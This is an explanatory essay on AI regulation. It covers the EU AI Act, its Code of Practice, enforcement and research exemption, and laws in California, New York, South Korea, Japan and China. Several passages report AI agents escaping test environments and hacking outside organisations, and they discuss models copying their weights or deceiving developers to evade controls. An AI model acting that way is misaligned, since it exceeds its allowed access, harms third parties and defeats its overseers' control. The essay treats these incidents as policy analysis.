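Legislators could avoid setting a numerical limit by requiring companies to stop a dangerous system "as quickly as is reasonable". Lawyers call this a standard, whereas a requirement to stop it "within 60 seconds" is a rule. A company knows in advance what a rule requires, and an inspector can enforce this one with a stopwatch. Under a broad standard, the company may learn what was reasonable only when a court decides after an accident. This uncertainty is hardest on small developers, who can't afford as much legal advice.

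However, a precise rule goes out of date quickly in AI. If agents work ten times faster next year, they will do as much in 60 seconds as today's agents do in ten minutes, so the same limit will permit ten times as much damage. A rule also encourages companies to do only what it requires. A broad standard adapts better, because a court could decide that a minute was reasonable in 2026 and much too long in 2028 without the legislature passing a new law.

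It is probably best to combine a general duty with a specific time limit. The statute would require companies to be able to stop a system before it does serious harm, and a regulator would set the time limit and revise it at least once a year. A company that missed the limit would always be in breach, but meeting it would not be a complete defence. Companies would lose some certainty, but they could not keep relying on a limit that everybody knew was obsolete.

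The regulator would still need technical knowledge to choose the number. Governments often get it from technical standards, documents in which engineers agree how to build, test or manage something. Although they share a name with legal standards, technical standards can be as precise as any legal rule.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. The auditor mainly examines how the organisation manages AI, so a developer could set itself a target of stopping a model within three hours, meet the target and keep its certificate even if three hours is too slow.

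The AI Risk Management Framework, also published in 2023, is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "manage", it suggests having a way to deactivate systems that do not perform as intended and making sure staff know who is responsible for doing so. This would help with the problem in September, when nobody stopped the run for hours, but NIST sets no time limit and can't punish anyone.

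European harmonised standards have more legal effect. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the AI Act. A developer may comply in another way, but must then prove that its method is good enough. However, CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and a committee that needs years to agree on a text can't keep up with models that change every month.

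Who sits on the committees also matters. OpenAI says it will work with other leading developers on "industry-led standards", with or without government support, and wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Its engineers should help write the test for an off-switch, since few others have built one at this scale. But the time limit depends on how much harm the public will accept, which is not an engineering question.

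### What medicine has that AI lacks

Even a well-drafted duty depends on people who are willing and able to carry it out. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that broad ethical principles influence what doctors do because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with its own norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

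A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. Doctors owe one to their patients, and their profession can punish them for violating it. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, so users can't trust them to put users' interests first when interpreting a principle. In the hospital example, the developer that decided whether to include an override, unlike the doctor, owes no such duty to the patient whose scan the machine misread.

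Since 2019, law has strengthened accountability more than any other principle. The EU and California can now fine developers of the most capable models, which nobody could do under the principles published that year. But these fines fall on companies. AI engineers don't need a licence, so they can't lose the right to practise for ignoring an alarm, as a doctor can.

There has been less progress on fiduciary duties. The Future of Life Institute's declaration would extend them to AI systems that do the work of doctors, lawyers, therapists or financial advisers, including duties to disclose conflicts of interest and obtain informed consent. This is a good answer to Mittelstadt, but it is only a proposal. A law would have to place the duty on a company, since an AI system can't pay damages. Legislators can't create a professional tradition by statute, but they can encourage professional norms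 by protecting engineers who report problems.

Mittelstadt may overstate the importance of fiduciary duties and professional tradition. Aircraft manufacturers owe passengers no fiduciary duty, yet flying is very safe, largely because regulators check designs before the aircraft carry passengers and investigators study every serious crash. Policymakers could model AI governance on aviation instead of medicine.

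But AI regulators can't yet rely on proven methods, the third item on Mittelstadt's list, as aviation regulators can. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. Legislators could make such documents compulsory now, but regulators would still have no reliable way to tell a sound safety case from one that only looks thorough.

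## What must developers do under EU law?

Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists the law's purposes, which include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", helping the single market work well, ensuring strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the article with the amendments of July 2026.

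A developer can't breach Article 1 of the EU AI Act, because it states the Act's purpose and imposes no duties. Article 3 defines more than 60 terms, but not "human-centric". Judges can use a statement of purpose to interpret an unclear clause, but Article 1 gives them little help because it endorses both protecting rights, which usually favours a strict reading, and supporting innovation, which usually favours a lenient one.

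The duties come later in the Act and depend on what the developer makes. Most begin when the developer places a model or system on the EU market, whether paid or free. They apply wherever the company has its headquarters, so OpenAI in San Francisco has the same duties as Mistral in Paris.

### What the Act bans

Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* lists eight practices that have been illegal since 2 February 2025. In slightly more detail, they are:

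- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause serious harm
- exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to sort people by traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
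- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

Under the AI Act, a company or public body that uses AI for social scoring risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. UNESCO's members had already agreed in 2021 that nobody should use AI this way. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. According to a European Commission review, enforcement has been slow partly because the rules on enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026 (the Forum puts the date a year earlier) and member states were still choosing the authorities responsible.

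*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans. One covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and the other covers AI used for "nudification", which means producing realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

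The new rule plainly bans apps sold for undressing strangers in photographs. General image generators are harder to judge. A developer may not put one on the market if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to make such images.

The law doesn't make clear how good the safeguards must be. The binding article requires them to "reliably prevent" the images, while the explanatory recital also allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. Suppose a generator blocks 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If people make 100 attempts a day, one image gets through every ten days, but if they make a million, 1,000 get through every day. A regulator might reasonably accept the filter in the small service and reject it in the large one. Under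 the recital, adequacy also depends on the state of the art, so a filter that passes this year may not pass once competitors have better ones.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act never mentions AGI and regulates general-purpose models instead. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. That compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so the category is much wider than the handful of models that governments worry about most.

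The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for the developers of these models. They must:

1. keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and give it to regulators on request
2. give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
4. publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

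The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Developers of models with a free and open-source licence and public weights are exempt from the duties to document the model and to provide information to other companies, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Suppose a company builds the hospital's scan reader on another developer's general-purpose model. Under Article 53, that developer would have to tell the company about the model's known limitations, which might include poor results on images from older scanners. The patient would have no right to the same information. Article 53 also does not require any level of safety, so a developer could meet all four duties with a dangerous model, provided it documented the model properly.

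According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), separate transparency rules have applied to chatbots and generators since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Developers whose generators were already on the market had four more months to add the marks, and that period has just ended.

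### Extra duties for the most capable models

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching Article 51's threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵ FLOP of training compute), or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the additional duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model adequately against cyberattacks.

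The duty to mitigate is the most important of these for AGI because, as Fortune reports, the Commission counts "loss of control" as a systemic risk, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The EU has therefore given named companies a legal duty to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI, which the New Delhi declaration didn't attempt. But Article 55 requires developers only to reduce the risk, and sets no level of risk at which they have to stop.

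The reporting duty also has a gap, because Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model broke into another company's computers and left without damaging anything, its developer could argue that none of these had happened. That argument might fail if, for instance, the model had copied personal data, so whether the developer had to report the break-in would depend on what the model found there.

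### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more precise rules for broad standards such as "adequate" and "undue delay". Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright explain how to comply with Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers Article 55 and is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

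Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, set criteria in advance for which risks they will accept, and test each model against them. They must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. In most cases they must let independent evaluators test it. They also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. This is the closest the EU's rules come to setting a point at which development must stop. Its weakness is that each developer chooses its own criteria, although the AI Office can challenge them.

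The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

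The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, which partly closes the gap in the Act's definition.

These deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' escape in July, so under a five-day rule it could have reported the escape almost three weeks after it happened and still met the deadline.

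OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't free Meta from the Act, because a developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. Signing doesn't establish compliance either. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which only harmonised standards do. Signatories get an easier way to show compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when setting a fine. The Code is voluntary, but the regulator can use it to judge whether a company has met its duties.

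### High-risk systems and the delay

The hospital's scan reader comes under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and safety-related AI in certain products, including medical devices. The developer's duties, as listed by Tech Jack Solutions, include managing risks throughout the system's life, checking the quality of training data, keeping logs, giving instructions to deployers and making the system accurate and secure. The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and have its conformity assessed before sale.

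None of these duties applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, the rules for sensitive uses will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The hospital's patient will probably have to wait until then for these rules to cover the scan reader, though ordinary medical-device law already does.

The case for the delay is that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules weren't ready on time. Developers would have had to guess what compliance meant and might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared, which would have hurt small companies most. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the changes, defends them in the European Parliament's *AI Act* as a way of "establishing legal certainty" while preserving the Act's structure.

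The case against the delay is that its burden falls on people affected by AI, who did nothing to cause it. A hiring system that screens 10,000 applicants a month will screen 160,000 during the extra 16 months without having to meet the Act's rules on data quality or logs. Standards are also only one way to comply. Legislators could have postponed only the duties that need detailed technical standards, such as accuracy and robustness, and started simpler ones, such as registration and instructions for use, on time. Postponing everything looks more generous to developers than the problem required.

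The Omnibus also lets developers avoid the new duties for longer. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The developer of the scan reader could launch it in July 2028 and sell it unchanged to private hospitals for years. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, even ones that would help patients. AI products change often, so many may lose the exemption within a few years.

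Other duties became permanently weaker. Developers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it and needn't guarantee any level of knowledge.

### What the Commission can do, and what it can charge

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now require documents and information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before August 2026, developers could decline its requests. According to Agence Europe, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, explained the change to members of the European Parliament who doubted that the EU had the expertise for this work. At the time, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI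 safety.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15 percent |
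| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 percent |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3 percent |

A small developer therefore faces a higher maximum fine relative to its size than a large one, although any fine must be proportionate. Fast growth also lowers the maximum relative to a company's current turnover. If turnover doubles from €10 billion to €20 billion, the maximum for that year is still €300 million, or 1.5 percent of the new turnover.

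That fine may be too small to deter some companies. In the off-switch example, it took a fine of $200 million to deter a company that expected to get caught one time in ten. The Commission could impose €200 million only on a company with a turnover of at least €6.7 billion. For smaller companies, the power to take a model off the European market is probably the greater threat.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it a chance to be heard. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

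The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises them. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to explain how a system works. If the company refuses, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income. For a company that takes in €36.5 billion a year, the maximum would be €5 million a day.

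### The first investigations

The European Commission's first test concerns agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of their test environments last summer and hacked other organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers took effect. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Commission also held a special meeting of its scientific panel about loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

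Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story cited on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It can fine a developer if such a reply contains incorrect or misleading information.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

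Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because they happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

The wording gives them a good case. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion applies even if a company plans to sell the model, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* extends it to "product-oriented" research. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, gives the same interpretation of both provisions.

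Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions". An agent that hacks a real company has acted in the real world, but MLex (2026) finds it unclear how the exception applies to an escape from a supposedly closed test. The definition in Article 3 does not help the Commission. It describes a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended to test an agent on another company's computers. A court could extend the phrase to accidents only by setting aside most of the definition.

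The Commission has a better argument about timing. The exemption covers only what happens before release, so it matters whether the escaped model had already been released. Suppose a developer releases a model in Europe in January and the same model escapes from a test in March. The test came after release, when the duties under Article 55 already applied. Those duties include assessing risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. If the escaped model was a new version, the two sides would have to argue about whether it counted as a new model. The Commission's guidelines take a broad view of what counts as the same model, treating further training by the same developer as part of one model's life.

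The Commission could argue that the AI Act covers a model that a company has used internally but never released. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a general-purpose model also counts as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a company that let its engineers work with such a model before release might already have put it into service. But the Act defines putting into service as supplying a system for use "in the Union", and an American company could answer that its engineers used the model only in California.

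On this wording, the Commission has a reasonable case against either company if its escaped model was already on sale in Europe, but otherwise a weak one. It may do better to investigate how the companies assess and contain the models they sell, using the escapes as evidence that their methods fail. People familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption wouldn't protect the companies from other laws, because Article 2(8) requires research to comply with the rest of EU law, including data protection.

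The exemption makes sense for most research, since a model that stays inside a laboratory can't harm the public. It works badly for the most capable models, because developers often first learn what these models can do by testing them, sometimes with safeguards switched off. Lawmakers are already debating whether to update the Act, and they could keep the exemption for contained research but end it whenever a test affects computers or people outside the developer's control.

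## What must developers do under laws outside the EU?

California, South Korea, Japan and China all have AI laws in force, and New York's law on the most capable models takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties are mostly small, with none in Japan's law and a maximum of $1 million for a single breach of California's main law. The United States has no federal law on building frontier models, so federal officials and California's attorney general are turning to much older laws against unfair business practices.

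### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

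Every frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a report giving the model's intended uses, its languages and a way to contact the company, as ZwillGen explains. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators, protect model weights and manage the risks of models that only their own staff use. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for these internal models, normally every three months.

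A large developer must also follow its own framework, which makes a voluntary commitment binding. But the company still writes the framework, and a company with a vaguer one would be harder to accuse of breaking it. The wording of OpenAI's framework caused a dispute within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

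The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An AI system that misread hospital scans and misdiagnosed 30 patients would not meet this definition, even if its developer had used enough compute for the law to apply.

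Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. There are four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
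- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but California decided that the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out the first and third kinds of reportable incident. The fourth kind fit best, but it required proof of both deception and a higher risk of catastrophe. The law in effect requires developers to report disasters but leaves out most near misses, which regulators need to know about to prevent disasters.

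OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This proposal would have covered the July attack without requiring an injury. It would not cover agents that attacked only their own developer's systems, although such attacks may give earlier warning.

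Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and only from large developers. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training last year and sold nothing would have to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. Large developers can be fined at most $1 million per violation, a two-hundredth of the fine needed to deter the company in the off-switch example. Fines for several violations would add up, but the EU can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros.

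### Who may report a danger?

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A technician who noticed that AI agents were using a forbidden internet connection might not qualify. California's general labour law would still protect the technician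 for reporting a suspected breach of law, but a dangerous experiment may be legal, and reporting it might then not be protected. "Illusion" is therefore a fair description of the technician's position, though it is too strong for safety researchers, because the AI law covers their job.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than SB 53 and became more like it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

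The amendments to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million for large developers. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original figures, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Davis Polk notes. The attorney general can sue those that make false statements or fail to report, but people harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

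New York's law still differs from California's in two important ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and the department can make detailed rules. That power may matter more than the deadline, because an official could clarify a duty without waiting for the legislature.

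RAISE has no whistleblower clause, but New York's general labour law protects workers in any job who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The technician might therefore be better off in New York.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law is much broader than either American one. Since 22 January 2026, it has applied to companies that develop AI or offer products or services that use it. They must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label generated content. High-impact AI covers sensitive uses such as hiring, lending, energy and medical devices.

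The hospital's scan reader would count as high-impact. Its developer would need a risk management plan, a way to explain results as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, and people to supervise the system. The Act also defines an "affected person" as somebody whose life, safety or basic rights an AI system significantly affects. This includes the patient, who has none of the roles used in most AI laws. Under the Act's basic principles, affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, within technical and reasonable limits. This principle carries no fine, but it goes further than the OECD's version, which did not identify the patient as a separate party.

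Developers have further duties for models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and also meet tests of how advanced and how risky they are. They must identify, assess and reduce the risks of these models throughout their life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Foreign companies above certain sizes, such as those averaging a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative whom the ministry can contact.

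Enforcement is the weak part. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, or about one minute's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion. It applies if a company fails to tell users about AI, fails to appoint a representative or defies an order from the ministry. If a developer neglected the safety duties, the ministry would therefore first order it to stop or correct the problem, and could fine it only for ignoring the order. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest one could come on 22 January 2027.

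The ministry could have limited the grace period to companies below a certain size. Some grace period is defensible, because companies need time to learn which of their systems are high-impact and small firms may have no lawyer who can tell them, but a developer with a 10²⁶ FLOP model can afford a lawyer.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, mainly promotes AI adoption. It sets up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national plan. Businesses that develop or use AI must try to follow the Act's principles and must cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. The Act contains no fines and no power to order a model off the market.

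In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, but could not have fined the company under the AI Promotion Act for refusing. The government relies instead on other laws that apply to AI, such as those on defamation and personal data, and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with officials. This approach may work with a Japanese company that sells to ministries, but is less likely to work with a foreign one that doesn't.

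Japan's Act gives developers no duty in the sense used for the other laws, because it sets no consequences for failing to cooperate.

### Labels and artificial companions in China

China regulates particular uses of AI instead of having one general law. Under its labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, AI services that generate content must add two labels. One must be visible or audible, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. The other is stored in the file's metadata and records that the content is AI-generated and which service made it.

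Social networks and other platforms then have to check each file:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
2. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI.

A service may leave out the visible mark if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. Other laws set the penalties. Sharing these duties is more thorough than placing them on developers alone, since a picture usually reaches people through a platform. It also helps the authorities trace who made a picture, which could expose satirists as well as fraudsters.

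China's second set of rules, on human-like interactive AI, took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, so ordinary customer-service bots are not affected. Providers must make clear to users that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. They may not offer children virtual partners or relatives. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the rules with other agencies and can have a service suspended.

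The regulator's first draft, from December 2025, would have gone further by requiring a human to take over a conversation if the user explicitly mentioned suicide. This strict form of human control would be expensive. If a service had 10 million daily users and one in 10,000 mentioned suicide, staff would have to take over 1,000 conversations a day. Untrained staff might also do worse than a good automatic referral to a crisis line. The draft also required training data to reflect "core socialist values", which concerns what users may hear more than whether a chatbot harms them.

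### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, binds "operators" of companion chatbots, which are systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator must also have a published procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report the number of these referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

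Children get more protection. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct.

These duties apply only to users whom the operator knows to be children, which gives a careless operator a reason not to ask users' ages. The three-hour interval between reminders is also lenient. A child could talk to a chatbot for two hours and 50 minutes every evening, almost 20 hours a week, without the operator having to send a reminder, whereas in China the same child would get one every evening.

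SB 243 gives individuals more power to enforce it than the other laws do. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. If 10,000 children each proved an injury from one violation, the operator would owe at least $10 million, ten times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Parents can sue without persuading the attorney general to take up their case, but they have to prove that the violation caused the injury, which is hard if a child was already unwell before using the chatbot.

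### Do the duties match the label?

| Law and start date | Who has duties | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation |
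| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Companies that develop or offer AI | Tell users about AI; manage the risks of high-impact systems and the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, after the grace period |
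| Japan, AI Promotion Act (September 2025) | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperate with government measures | National government | None |
| China, labelling rules (September 2025) | Generators, platforms and app stores | Visible and hidden labels | Internet regulator and other agencies | Set by other laws |
| China, human-like AI rules (July 2026) | Providers of emotional companions | Break reminders; no virtual partners for children | Internet regulator and other agencies | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
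| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicide procedure; extra protection for known minors | Injured users, through the courts | $1,000 per violation or actual losses, whichever is greater |

The phrase "human-centred" doesn't indicate how much these laws require. Japan has used it most prominently, in its Social Principles of 2019, but imposes the weakest duties. South Korea's science ministry also put it in the title of its 2020 ethics standards. South Korea's AI Basic Act instead states its aim as protecting people's rights and dignity and improving their lives. Its duties on explanation and supervision fit that aim well, though its fines do not.

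China calls its approach "people-centred" mainly in its diplomacy. The purpose clauses of its two sets of rules are about orderly development of the industry, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. The ban on virtual partners for children protects people, but neither set of rules would help a citizen object to AI that the state uses.

California and New York did not label their frontier AI laws, SB 53 and RAISE respectively, "human-centred". But these laws create some of the most specific duties concerning human control, because a developer's framework must address models that escape that control. They do little for rights or wellbeing in ordinary use. SB 243 also lacks the label, but it is the only law in the table that lets an injured person enforce its duties directly.

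### Can Washington override the states?

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous.

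The order did not repeal any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. Congress can override a state law by passing a federal one, and a court can strike down a state law that violates the constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has made this argument against every such federal move since December 2025. Developers in California therefore still have to comply with SB 53.

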